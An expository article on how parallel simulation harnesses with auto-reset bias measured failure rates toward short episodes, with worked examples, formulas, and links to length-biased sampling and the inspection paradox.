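# How parallel evaluation distorts measured failure rates when failures end early

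## How parallel evaluation works and what a failure rate measures

Parallel evaluation tests a simulated agent, such as the controller of a walking robot or a self-driving car, in many copies of the same simulation at once. The agent attempts a task thousands of times, and the tester reports the failure rate, which is the share of attempts that failed. Engineers use this rate to compare controllers and to judge whether one is safe enough to try on real hardware. The rate depends on both the agent and which attempts the testing code counts. That choice is easy to get wrong in a parallel run because shorter attempts finish first.

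The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the simulated world that responds to those actions is the environment. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset to its end. A reset puts the environment into a starting state, usually with some randomness, and the probabilities of the possible starting states make up the reset distribution. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used open-source interface between agents and environments, defines a reset as one random draw from that distribution.

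The random draw of the starting state can be narrow or wide. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, documents a simulated walking figure in *Humanoid*. The figure starts upright with its torso at a height of 1.4, and the simulator adds a random number between −0.01 and 0.01 to each position and velocity. *GOTT* (2026), a paper on grasping with robot hands, uses a much wider distribution. Each reset picks a resting pose for the object and a matching pose for the hand, shifts both by up to 5 centimetres along each horizontal axis, and turns them by a random angle.

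### Why simulators run many copies together

Many current simulators run on graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers in parallel. A single simulated world is too little work to use a GPU fully. *IR-SIM* (2026), a paper on a navigation simulator, found that with one world on the GPU, the bottleneck was launching operations and transferring data rather than computation.

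In a larger batch, more worlds share that fixed overhead. *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) timed a driving simulator with twelve vehicles in each world. Stepping took 27.0 seconds for 64 worlds and 28.4 seconds for 1,024. The paper's safety study used about 259,000 runs of such worlds. At those speeds, stepping them all would take about 30 hours in batches of 64 and about two hours in batches of 1,024.

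How many copies fit depends on the computing resources each simulated world needs. The example training command in *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robot learning, starts 4,096 copies. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its own framework, gives timings for 16,384 copies spread over eight GPUs. By contrast, *NavVerse* (2026), a robot navigation benchmark, fits at most three simulations on one GPU.

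Towers and colleagues describe the copies as identical and independent, each with its own draw from the reset distribution. That seems to hold well enough for averages, though Zhu and colleagues found a numerical side effect of batching. When they changed the batch size, 70 to 112 of 768 individual vehicle outcomes changed, compared with at most 2 when they reran the same batch. The mean share of vehicles that got through did not shift.

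### One pass through the loop

The evaluation harness is the code that runs the agent, restarts episodes, decides which ones count and computes the score. With N environment copies, it repeats one short cycle. In the order that *Isaac Lab* gives:

1. The policy reads N observations, one per copy, and returns N actions.
2. The simulator applies the actions and advances the physics of every copy by one control step.
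3. The simulator adds one to each copy's step counter and checks the conditions for ending. Each copy gets two true-or-false flags, one for an end that the task caused and one for a time limit.
4. The simulator computes N rewards, the numbers from which a learning algorithm learns.
5. The simulator resets the copies whose episodes ended, sets their counters to zero, leaves the others alone, and computes the N observations for the next cycle.

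The harness reads the flags, checks whether each ended episode succeeded or failed, and determines whether to count it. Because copies restart at different times, they can be at different points in their episodes. For example, if the robot in copy 7 falls at step 38 of a walking test, then by step 100 that copy is 62 steps into its second episode, while other copies may still be in their first.

### Auto-reset and its three modes

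The restart in the last step of the cycle is called the auto-reset. Without it, a copy whose episode had ended would sit idle until the slowest copy finished. In *The Value of Autoresetting*, Gymnasium contributor pseudo-rnd-thoughts calls that waiting "incredibly inefficient" when episodes differ in length.

Gymnasium offers three modes, which differ in when the restart happens and what the harness receives around that time. Towers (2025) explains them with example code in *Deep Dive*. The table is based on the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.vector.sync_vector_env*.

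| Mode | The call on which an episode ends returns | The following call |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step | the old episode's last observation and reward, with an end flag set to true | ignores the action, resets the copy, and returns the new episode's first observation with reward 0 and both flags false |
| Same-step | the new episode's first observation, with the old episode's last reward and end flag; the old episode's last observation and information go into separate fields, `final_obs` and `final_info` | is an ordinary first step of the new episode |
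| Disabled | the old episode's last observation and reward, with an end flag set to true | raises an error unless the harness has already reset the ended copy |

In next-step mode, an episode of 50 actions takes 51 calls because the restart uses one. In same-step mode, the ordinary information field already describes the new episode when the end flag arrives, so the harness has to read the old episode's outcome from `final_info`. In disabled mode, the harness has to reset a finished copy itself before the batch can advance, so that copy cannot stay idle while the others continue.

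Older code may be written for a different reset mode than newer code. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, Gymnasium reset environments in the same step until version 1.0 (October 2024), which moved resets to the next step. Version 1.1 (February 2025) added support for all three modes because some users needed the old behaviour. Farama Foundation's *Vectorize*, the reference page for batched environments, lists next-step as the default. In the cycle above, Isaac Lab resets before it computes observations, so it effectively uses same-step mode. ManiSkill, a simulator for object manipulation, supports only same-step resets, according to its *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*.

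### Termination and truncation

The simulator keeps two end flags because episodes end for two kinds of reasons. Termination means that something in the task ended the episode, such as a fall, a collision or reaching the goal. Truncation means that something outside the task ended it, usually a time limit. Towers and colleagues paraphrase truncation as "The episode could keep going, but we ran out of time".

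Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single "done" flag for both termination and truncation until version 0.26. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the flag was split because training often depends on the difference. Many learning algorithms estimate the reward still to come, which is zero after a termination but generally not after a truncation, and many users had treated the two alike. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

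The distinction between termination and truncation is not always obvious. On the same page, a time limit counts as termination if it is built into the task. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, it does not matter whether the car is about to crash just past the finish line. If the finish is a truncation, training rewards the agent for driving as though the race would continue, so it drives more safely near the end.

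Neither flag records success or failure. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists task success, task failure and a robot falling down as examples of termination. The harness therefore needs another rule to determine each episode's outcome, and that rule varies considerably by type of task.

### Early failures and late failures

In walking tasks, an early end is usually a failure. Gymnasium's Humanoid terminates when the torso's height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0, and otherwise runs until truncation at 1,000 steps, about 15 seconds of simulated time. An evaluator who counts falls can record a failure at step 80 or 300, but no success before step 1,000. mjlab's *Terminations* describes the same setup for legged robots. A condition named "fallen" ends the episode as a failure when the robot tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees, and a separate time-out truncates it.

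Driving follows this pattern when the task is just to keep going. In highway-env, a driving environment whose code the Farama Foundation hosts, a crash terminates the episode, while a car that avoids crashing drives on until the episode is truncated at 40 seconds. The pattern is weaker when the car has a destination, because a successful drive can also be short. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, arriving terminates the episode, as does leaving the road (*Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*).

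In object manipulation, by contrast, successes often end early and failures run to the time limit. A robot arm that has to lift a cube finishes once the cube is up. An arm that keeps missing has no definite moment of failure, so it continues until time runs out. UniROS's *Source code for realros.wrappers.time_limit_wrapper*, which enforces time limits on robot tasks, makes this assumption explicit by setting the truncation flag at the limit and recording success as false if the task has reported no result. *LabOSBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate scientific instruments through a computer, likewise gives an agent 50 steps for each subtask. The agent succeeds if it meets the condition within those steps and otherwise fails when they run out.

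Many tasks are mixed. *γ-Scape* (2026), an environment for mobile robots, by default ends an episode after the first action that meets the success condition, but it also ends one when a failure is unrecoverable. In *NavVerse*, a robot can fail early, by falling or stopping in the wrong place, or late, by wandering until 300 seconds have passed. GOTT avoids the issue because every episode lasts exactly 60 steps.

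Whether a failure ends an episode early is often a setting. Humanoid has a switch that keeps the simulation running after a fall. ManiSkill's *Setup* documents a setting that keeps a copy running after success or failure. *SceneFactory* (2026), the paper on the simulator that SceneFactory-3D extends, evaluates its cars in an "invincible mode", which logs collisions but lets the cars keep driving. A car that has hit another can still reach its goal, in which case the same drive counts toward both the collision rate and the success rate.

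### The quantity to be estimated

The true failure rate is the probability that one episode, started from the reset distribution and run to its end, fails. Write F = 1 for an episode that fails and F = 0 for one that succeeds, and let s₀ be the starting state. Then the true failure rate p is

p = Pr(F = 1), with s₀ drawn from the reset distribution and the episode run to its end.

The failure rate p is an average over starting states, each weighted by how often a reset produces it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the vehicles' physics and the controllers are both deterministic, so apart from rounding effects, the starting state alone determines the outcome for a given road and controller. Most other simulations also have randomness during the episode, and p averages over that too. Each value of p applies to one policy in one environment with one set of end conditions. It is a rate per episode,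 not per hour or per kilometre.

A failure rate also needs a definition of failure that covers every kind of failure the evaluator cares about. Zhu and colleagues warn against counting only collisions, because a vehicle that fails early in some other way has less opportunity to collide. Their main measure is whether a vehicle passed the road closure without first colliding, leaving the road or entering the closed lane.

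To estimate p, the harness counts K episodes and divides the number of failures by K. If the episodes are independent and the harness chose them without regard to how they would turn out, the estimate is right on average and has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For a true failure rate of 10 per cent and 1,000 episodes, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. Running more copies lets the harness collect more episodes in the same time, which reduces the random error but not any error from how it chose the episodes.

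### Three rules for which episodes count

An evaluator who runs 100 copies in parallel and wants about 500 episodes has to decide when to stop and which episodes to score. Under the first-to-finish rule, the harness stops when K episodes have finished across all copies and scores those K. With K = 500, it stops at the 500th finish and drops the episodes still running.

Under the fixed-window rule, the harness runs for T steps and scores every episode that finishes in that time. The evaluator picks T in advance, perhaps from a guess at the average episode length, and learns how many episodes finished only after the run. As before, some episodes are still running when the harness stops.

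A fixed quota sets, before the run, how many episodes of each copy the harness will run to the end and score. With 100 copies the quota would be five. A copy that finishes its five early may keep stepping with the rest of the batch, but the harness ignores everything it does after that. The smallest quota is one, called first-episode scoring, where only each copy's first episode counts. Zhu and colleagues scored their driving study this way.

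## Why episodes that end early are counted too often

The first-to-finish and fixed-window rules both over-count short episodes. Reia and Fontanari (2026), in *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes*, analysed this bias for any set of parallel processors that start a new run as soon as the previous one ends. Their model uses random run lengths, but the same effect can be counted by hand when the lengths are fixed.

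### The example, step by step

A harness starts 1,000 copies at the same moment. Each episode has a 10% chance of failing, which is the true failure rate. Every failure comes at step 10, and every success comes at step 100.

For simplicity, we assume here that restarts take no steps, unlike in next-step mode. The counts below are averages over many runs of the harness, so the counts from a single run would vary around them.

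At step 10, 100 copies fail and restart. Their second episodes have the same 10% chance of failing, so 10 copies fail again at step 20, and one of those fails a third time at step 30. No copy can succeed before step 100. Until then the harness records only failures, and with p for the true failure rate their number approaches

1,000 × (p + p² + p³ + …) = 1,000 × p/(1 − p) = 111.

At step 100, the 900 copies that never failed complete their first episode successfully and restart. Ten steps later, 90 of those 900 fail, while 90 of the copies that failed at step 10 complete their second episode successfully.

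| Step | New failures | New successes | Failures so far | Successes so far | Failure rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 111 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 111 | 900 | 11.0% |
| 110 | 90 | 90 | 201 | 990 | 16.9% |
| 120 | 18 | 9 | 219 | 999 | 18.0% |
| 130 to 150 | 3 | 1 | 222 | 1,000 | 18.2% |

Almost nothing finishes between step 150 and step 200, when the next wave of successes arrives.

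### Stopping at the first K finishes

Under the first-to-finish rule, the evaluator chooses a row of this table by choosing K. With K = 100, the harness stops at step 10 or soon after and reports a failure rate of about 100%. (Now and then fewer than 100 failures occur before step 100 and a few successes fill the gap, so the average over many runs is 99%.)

With K = 500, the sample contains all 111 early failures and 389 of the 900 successes from step 100. The measured rate is 111/500, or 22%. An unbiased sample of 500 would contain 50 failures on average. With K = 1,000, the sample contains the same 111 failures but 889 successes, so the measured rate falls to 11%.

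For any K from 111 to 1,011, the number of failures stays at 111, so the measured rate is 111/K. A larger K does not always give a more accurate rate. K = 1,200 gives about 17%, which is worse than K = 1,000, because the extra 200 episodes are the last 11 successes from step 100 and 189 episodes that finish at steps 110 and 120, about half of which are failures.

*Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing* (Zhang and Chen, 2017) explains the reordering by treating episodes as customers in a queue and copies as servers. With one server, customers leave in the order they arrived, so the first K to leave are also the first K to arrive. With many servers, customers who need little time leave before others who arrived earlier, so the first K to leave are a sample of the quick customers.

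Counting short episodes too often distorts the measured failure rate only if short and long episodes fail at different rates. In *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) trace the problem to this kind of dependence between a run's result and its computing time. They avoid it by using results in an order fixed before the runs begin.

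This mistake is easy to make in a few lines of code. *Evaluation*, written by the developers of Syllabus (a library for training agents on a changing sequence of tasks), gives the example of an evaluator that runs a batch of environments and saves the first 10 results. The average reward is then biased towards short episodes, which probably earned less.

Reia and Fontanari observed the bias under this stopping rule in a much messier simulation, the Axelrod model of how culture spreads. Sites on a grid copy traits from similar neighbours until nothing more can change. Near a critical setting, the grid settles into either a few large cultural regions, which takes a long time, or many small fragments, which usually happens much sooner.

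Reia and Fontanari ran 500 processors on a 200 × 200 grid and stopped after 50,000 completed runs. For comparison, they followed 5,000 first runs to the end, whatever the outcome. They found that the pooled results over-represented the fragmented grids.

### Stopping after T steps

To apply the fixed-window rule, we read the same table by step. At T = 99, the harness has recorded 111 failures and no successes, so the measured failure rate is 100%. The rate falls to 11.0% at T = 100. The next rows continue the count beyond step 150.

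| Window T | Failures | Successes | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 111 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 111 | 900 | 11.0% |
| 150 | 222 | 1,000 | 18.2% |
| 200 | 222 | 1,810 | 10.9% |
| 250 | 333 | 2,000 | 14.3% |
| 300 | 333 | 2,729 | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,111 | 9,349 | 10.6% |
| 1,050 | 1,221 | 9,998 | 10.9% |

The measured rate forms a sawtooth when plotted against T. It drops at each multiple of 100, when a wave of copies succeeds together. Those copies restart, and the ones that fail do so within a few dozen steps. The rest don't finish until the next multiple of 100, so the rate climbs and stays high until then.

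The height of each tooth has a simple formula. Just before step 100k, a typical copy has had k starts from which it could fail quickly but time for only k − 1 successes. The measured rate is then

kp/(k − 1 + p).

For k = 2 this is 2p/(1 + p), which gives 18.2% when p is 10%. For k = 3 it gives 14.3%, and for k = 11 it gives 10.9%.

By step 150 the harness has started 2,222 episodes, of which 1,222 have finished and 1,000 are still running. Ten per cent of all started episodes, or 222, will end in failure. A failure takes only ten steps, so practically all 222 have already happened, and nearly all of the 1,000 running episodes will succeed. The finished episodes therefore contain 222 failures, 100 more than the 122 expected in an unbiased sample of 1,222.

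At T = 100 the surplus among finished episodes is much smaller, at just 10 failures. The harness has started 2,011 episodes, of which 201 will fail. Only 111 have failed so far, and the other 90 failures will come from the 900 copies that have just restarted.

In general, with N copies and M finished episodes,

measured rate − p ≈ (pN − D)/M,

where D is the number of running episodes that will end in failure. The surplus pN − D can never exceed pN, which is 100 in this example. M keeps growing, by about 11 episodes per step. At T = 1,050 the surplus is 99, but it is spread over 11,219 finished episodes and adds only 0.9 percentage points.

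*Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1991) uses the same accounting. It relies on Wald's equation, a theorem about sums with a random number of terms. If each processor also finishes the run in progress when time expires, the equation applies and the pooled average converges to the true value, but the equation does not apply if the evaluator discards those runs.

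For long windows, D settles down and the bias approaches

p(1 − p)(L_S − L_F)/T,

where L_S and L_F are the average lengths of successes and failures. Reia and Fontanari derive this expression for run lengths that follow exponential distributions, and the accounting above leads to the same leading term here. In the example it equals 0.1 × 0.9 × 90/T, or 8.1/T. At T = 1,050 that is 0.8 percentage points, slightly below the exact 0.9, because the copies have not fully drifted out of step.

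The sharp teeth in the measured rate depend on episodes having fixed lengths and starting together. In Reia and Fontanari's model, random episode lengths blur the waves, and the measured rate declines smoothly towards the true one. Many real tasks probably fall between these two cases. In a walking task, robots fall at different times, but every robot that stays up reaches the time limit on the same step, so the first drop is still sudden. In Gymnasium's Humanoid, that drop would come at step 1,000.

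Training data can show related cyclical shifts. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes them to environment copies that reset together while the learning algorithm collects only a few steps at a time.

### When successes end first

The bias changes sign when successes end sooner than failures. Suppose a robot arm picks up an object at step 50 in 60% of episodes. In the other 40%, it keeps missing until the time limit at step 100 and the harness scores a failure, so the true failure rate is 40%.

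At step 50, 600 of the 1,000 copies succeed and restart. At step 100, 360 of those 600 succeed again, and the 400 copies that never succeeded run out of time. The harness has recorded 960 successes and 400 failures, so with T = 100 it reports a failure rate of 400/1,360, or 29.4%. At any T from 50 to 99, it would report no failures.

The first-to-finish rule biases the measured failure rate in the same direction. With K = 500, all the counted episodes are successes that ended at step 50. With K = 1,000, the harness counts 600 successes and then 400 of the 760 episodes that end together at step 100. If it picks those 400 without regard to outcome, about 211 of them are failures and the measured failure rate is 21%.

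Longer windows help here too. The formula gives a bias of −12/T, and at T = 1,000 the measured rate is 38.8%.

In some real evaluations, most failures come late. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a paper on robot agents that revise their own control software, all 1,568 failed episodes used up their step budget. If successful episodes in such a task end sooner, a fixed window makes the agent look better than it is. The direction of the bias can also differ within one benchmark. In *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), some game environments produce mostly early deaths and others produce a mixture of outcomes.

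In a safety evaluation, over-counting successes makes failures look rarer than they are. Over-counting falls or collisions makes a controller look worse than it is, which may waste engineering time or lead a team to reject a good design.

### More copies do not remove the bias

Adding copies reduces random error but does not correct the bias. In the early-failure example with T = 150, the standard error falls from about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 copies to 0.3 with 10,000, but the estimates centre on 18.2% in both cases. The larger run has a narrower confidence interval, so the true rate of 10% lies even further outside it.

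Extra copies can increase the bias. The table gives the average measured failure rate for the same task, which has a true rate of 10%.

| Copies | Fixed window, T = 150 | First-to-finish, K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 18.0% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | about 100% |

Under the first-to-finish rule, each copy contributes fewer episodes as the number of copies grows. With 10,000 copies, about 1,000 fail at step 10, so the harness collects its 500 episodes before any copy has had time to succeed.

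Under the fixed-window rule, a copy that fails early goes on to finish more episodes than a copy that succeeds, so it gets more weight when the harness pools all episodes. A single copy has no others to outweigh, and the average over many separate one-copy runs is correct at T = 150. That average would still be wrong at T = 99, because a lone copy can record only failures in that time. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990), in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations*, analyse the bias that a time budget causes on a single processor.

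Zhang and Chen found the same pattern when they estimated an average run length from pooled results. The bias was worst with many processors or a short time budget. Reia and Fontanari calculated how large the remaining error can be when 25% of outcomes are fast and slow runs take five times as long as fast ones. As processors were added without limit, the pooled estimate of that share approached 33.6% with a budget of two average run lengths per processor, and 28.6% with a budget of five.

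A better formula cannot always correct the estimate either. Suppose the window is 99 steps and two tasks differ only at step 100, where every surviving episode succeeds in one task and fails in the other. The true failure rates are 10% and 100%, but the records are identical up to step 99, so no calculation based on those records alone can tell the tasks apart, however many copies produced them. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991) prove more generally that if some runs can outlast the window, no estimator that uses only the window's data is right for every task.

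### Long windows help slowly

The bias shrinks toward zero as the window length T grows. In the example, the bias of 8.1/T falls below one percentage point at about 810 steps and below a tenth of a point at 8,100 steps, which is 81 times the length of a successful episode.

Longer episodes require more steps per copy to keep the bias small. In a walking task where 10% of episodes end in a fall at step 100 and the rest reach a time limit at step 1,000, the bias is about 81/T, where T is the number of steps per copy. Keeping it below 0.1 percentage points therefore takes 81,000 steps per copy, or about 330 million simulated steps across 4,096 copies. Letting every copy finish one episode takes at most 1,000 steps per copy. For this reason, the *Evaluation Helper* in Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, divides the episodes among the copies in advance.

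The relative error does not shrink as failures become rarer. In the sawtooth formula, a small p gives a measured rate of about p × k/(k − 1). A window that ends just before the second wave of successes doubles the measured failure rate, whether the true rate is 1% or 0.01%, and one that ends just before the eleventh wave raises it by a tenth. The error may be small in percentage points, but the ratio matters when comparing the rate with a safety target.

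How the evaluator handles the last episode affects the bias more than moderately lengthening the run does. In their 1982 paper *A Renewal Theoretic Approach to Bias Reduction in Regenerative Simulations*, Meketon and Heidelberger estimated long-run averages from repeated cycles. They let the cycle in progress finish before stopping the simulation, which made the bias shrink in proportion to 1/t² instead of 1/t, where t is the length of the run.

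For the first-to-finish rule, the corresponding quantity is K/N, the average number of counted episodes per copy. Even a sample of 10,000 episodes averages fewer than three per copy when it comes from 4,096 copies.

### Comparisons between policies can reverse

A more careful defender of these rules would accept that the absolute numbers are wrong but argue that the ranking may still be correct. The errors may cancel if the evaluator tests every policy with the same harness and window.

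The errors in two policies' measured failure rates cancel only if the policies fail at similar times. Suppose the original policy fails in 10% of episodes, at step 10, and another policy fails in 12% of episodes, at step 90. Successful episodes end at step 100 for both. The original policy is safer by two percentage points.

With T = 150, the first policy's measured failure rate is 18.2%, as before. For the second policy, 120 copies fail at step 90 and 880 succeed at step 100. No restarted copy can finish again before step 180, so every copy contributes exactly one episode and the measured rate is the true 12%. The second policy is less safe than the first, but its measured failure rate is about six percentage points lower.

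| Window T | Fails 10% of the time, at step 10 | Fails 12% of the time, at step 90 | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0% | 12.0% | the 10% policy |
| 150 | 18.2% | 12.0% | the 12% policy |
| 250 | 14.3% | 12.0% | the 12% policy |
| 350 | 12.9% | 12.0% | the 12% policy |
| 450 | 12.2% | 12.0% | the 12% policy |
| 550 | 11.8% | 12.0% | the 10% policy |

The ranking is right at T = 100, wrong in the next four rows, and right again at T = 550. An evaluator who looked at only one window would have no sign that anything was wrong.

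The same mechanism can make a policy appear to fail less often when its true failure rate has not changed. Suppose an engineer changes the first policy so that it still fails in 10% of episodes, but at step 90 instead of step 10. At T = 150, its measured failure rate drops from 18.2% to 10.0%. The change may still be worth something, because the robot stays upright longer before it falls.

Measured failure rates still rank policies correctly when failures take the same time across policies and successes do too. In the original task with T = 150, true failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become measured rates of 9.5%, 18.2% and 33.3%. The order is correct, but the gaps are too wide. An evaluator would have to check the episode lengths before relying on this ranking, because changing a policy often changes when it fails as well as how often.

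### When there is no bias

If all episodes have the same length, none can finish early and be counted too often. ManiSkill's recommended evaluation ensures this by switching off resets after success or failure, so that all copies run to the time limit and end on the same step. The harness records whether the robot succeeded at any point and, separately, whether it was succeeding at the final step. The grasping episodes in GOTT are also equal in length, fixed at 60 steps.

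Episode lengths can also vary without distorting the measured failure rate, as long as length is unrelated to outcome. Suppose half of all episodes last 10 steps and half last 100, and 10% of each group fail. Both rules still count the short episodes too often, but the measured failure rate is still 10% because short and long episodes fail equally often.

The measured failure rate can be biased even when failures and successes have the same average length. Suppose every failure comes at step 55, while half the successes come at step 10 and half at step 100. Both average 55 steps, so the long-window formula gives a bias of zero. But a 50-step window records only the successes that end at step 10.

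The bias also disappears in a fixed window if every copy finishes the same number of episodes, as with the 12% policy at T = 150. An evaluator can hardly rely on this, because it depends on the policy's episode lengths.

Finally, a harness can weight every copy equally by computing a failure rate for each copy and averaging those rates, instead of pooling all finished episodes. Glynn and Heidelberger show that this average is unbiased if no episode can outlast the window. In the early-failure example with T = 150, the average is 10%, while the pooled rate for the same episodes is 18.2%. With T = 99 the method doesn't work, because 900 copies are still in their first episode and have no failure rate to average.

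## Length-biased sampling and the choice between episodes and steps

Sampling is length-biased when an item's chance of selection depends on its length. In the classical examples, the sample contains too many long items, whereas the previous section described samples with too many short ones. Parallel evaluation can produce either error, depending on whether the evaluator picks episodes that are still running or episodes that have finished.

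### The inspection paradox

Renewal theory is the branch of probability that deals with events separated by independent random gaps, such as buses arriving at a stop. An environment copy with auto-reset fits this description if each reset counts as an event and each episode as a gap.

Suppose buses arrive completely at random, ten minutes apart on average, and a passenger turns up at an arbitrary moment. The average wait is ten minutes, because the passenger's chance of landing in a given gap is proportional to the gap's length. The gap they land in therefore averages 20 minutes, and on average they wait half of that. This is the inspection paradox, also called the waiting-time paradox. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) finds fault with two other arguments. One is that the passenger arrives halfway through a ten-minute gap, on average, and so waits five minutes.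 The other reaches the right answer by reasoning that random arrivals have no memory, so it doesn't matter when the last bus came.

In general, if the gaps have density f(x) and mean μ, the gap around a random moment has density

x·f(x)/μ.

Its mean is E[X²]/E[X], where X is the length of an ordinary gap. This equals μ when all gaps are the same length and exceeds it otherwise.

In the running example, 10% of episodes fail at step 10 and 90% succeed at step 100, so the average episode lasts 91 steps. The episode in progress at a random step lasts 99 steps on average. The chance that it is a failing episode is 0.1 × 10/91, or 1.1%, although 10% of all episodes fail.

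### Weighted distributions

Selection in proportion to length is a special case of a more general idea. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) traces that idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher, who studied how the way researchers find families affects their estimates of how common a trait is. Two parents can both carry the gene for albinism without showing it, and researchers recognise such a couple only if at least one child is albino. Couples with no albino children are left out of the data, so albinism looks more common among the children of carriers than it is.

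Rao published a general treatment in 1965. If an item of size x enters the record with probability w(x), the recorded sizes have density

w(x)·f(x)/E[w(X)].

Rao called this a weighted distribution. Setting w(x) proportional to x gives the length-biased density of the inspection paradox.

Arratia and colleagues describe a case from the textile industry that David Cox analysed in 1969. To estimate the average length of fibres, workers gripped some with a pincer, removed the loose ones and measured the rest. The pincer was more likely to miss short fibres, so the estimate was too high. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes the same problem in shopping mall interviews, where interviewers are more likely to meet shoppers who stay longer.

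The weight can also fall as size increases. In the 1940s Rao helped to analyse remains from Jebel Moya, an ancient cemetery in Sudan. Pyne (2020), in *On Weighted Distributions and Applications*, recounts that only 98 skulls had survived decades of poor storage. Rao suspected that large skulls break more easily, which would make the intact ones too small on average. In at least two collections, researchers estimated the capacity of the broken skulls from their remaining measurements and found it larger on average than that of the intact ones. Finished episodes in a short window are biased in the same way, because a longer episode is less likely to be recorded whole.

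An analyst who knows the weight can sometimes correct for it. Rao asked students at lectures in several countries how many brothers and sisters they had. The families of 1,206 male students contained 3,734 boys and 2,501 girls, so 60% of the children were boys. A family with more sons has more chances of sending one to the lecture, so its weight is proportional to the number of sons. Leaving each respondent out of the count corrects for this weighting and lowers the share of boys to 50.3%.

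### Length bias in cancer screening

A test can detect many tumours before they cause symptoms. In 1969 the biostatisticians Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib modelled a single screening examination, with this pre-clinical state followed by a clinical one. Their aim was to estimate lead time, the time gained by early diagnosis, according to their summary, which Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016) reproduce in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions*.

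A screening examination can find only tumours that are in the pre-clinical state that day. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that screening therefore finds tumours in proportion to how long this state lasts, which favours slow-growing ones. Slow-growing tumours also tend to be less deadly. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* warns that patients whose cancer was found by screening may therefore live longer even if early treatment did nothing for them. One safeguard it describes is to compare overall mortality between screened and unscreened groups, which doesn't depend on which tumours the examination found.

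The bias matters for both tumours and simulated robots because length is related to outcome. Slow-growing tumours have better outcomes, and so do long episodes in a walking task.

### Running episodes and finished episodes

A 1966 survey of tourists in Morocco, which Rao also discusses, sampled both stays in progress and stays that were ending. A statistics institute asked 3,000 tourists in hotels about the length of their stay and got an average of 17.8 days. It also asked 12,321 tourists leaving at the border and got an average of 9.0 days. Officials distrusted the hotel figure and discarded it.

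The hotel survey sampled stays in progress, so a tourist who stayed for 20 days had ten times as many days on which to meet an interviewer as one who stayed for two. The border survey sampled stays as they ended, and each stay ends only once, so longer stays were no more likely to be sampled. Length bias could account for the whole difference between the two surveys' average stays if the standard deviation of the stays was about 8.9 days, nearly as large as their mean.

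Sampling tourists as they left Morocco didn't favor short stays, because the country already had tourists when the survey began. Long stays that had started weeks before were ending alongside short ones. A parallel evaluation usually starts with every copy at a reset, so no episode of 100 steps can have ended by step 50, and a sample of the episodes finished by then underrepresents long ones.

Zelen worked out the weights for both kinds of sample in a chapter of *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (Nikulin, Commenges and Huber, 2006). The chapter covers people of age z and a disease that is equally likely to begin at any age. Among those living with the disease, a duration t shorter than z has a weight proportional to t. Among those who have died of it, the weight is proportional to 1 − t/z, so short durations are over-represented. As z grows, this second weight approaches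 1 for every duration and the bias among the dead disappears.

The same reasoning applies to episodes whose starts are spread evenly over a window of T steps. An episode of length x has finished by the end of the window if it started in the first T − x steps, and is still running if it started in the last x steps. These two counts add up to T for every length, so the finished and running episodes together are a fair sample. If short episodes are overrepresented among the finished ones, long episodes are overrepresented among those still running.

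The table compares five ways to sample episodes from a window, using the running example with starts again spread evenly over time.

| Episodes that the evaluator scores | Weight of an episode of length x | Failure rate with a 150-step window |
|---|---|---|
| Those that start and finish inside the window | 150 − x | 24% |
| Those that start inside the window, all run to their end | the same for all | 10% |
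| Those that finish inside the window, including any that started before it | the same for all | 10% |
| Those with any part inside the window | 150 + x | 7% |
| Those running at one moment | x | 1.1% |

The fixed-window rule belongs in the top row because no episode starts before the window opens. Its measured rate at T = 150 was 18.2% rather than 24% because every copy began a fresh episode at step 0, so more of the long episodes had time to finish. The first-to-finish rule favours short episodes for the same reason, but its stopping time depends on how quickly the episodes end.

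Some precautions that seem sensible favour long episodes. Suppose an evaluator distrusts the early part of a run, so at step 20,000 they stop all restarts, let each of the 1,000 copies finish its current episode, and score only those episodes. Every copy contributes one complete episode, but on average only 11 of them fail, because the evaluator sampled the episodes in progress at one moment, as the hotel survey did with guests. Someone who draws random frames from recorded video and looks up how each frame's episode ended will also find a failure rate of about 1.1%.

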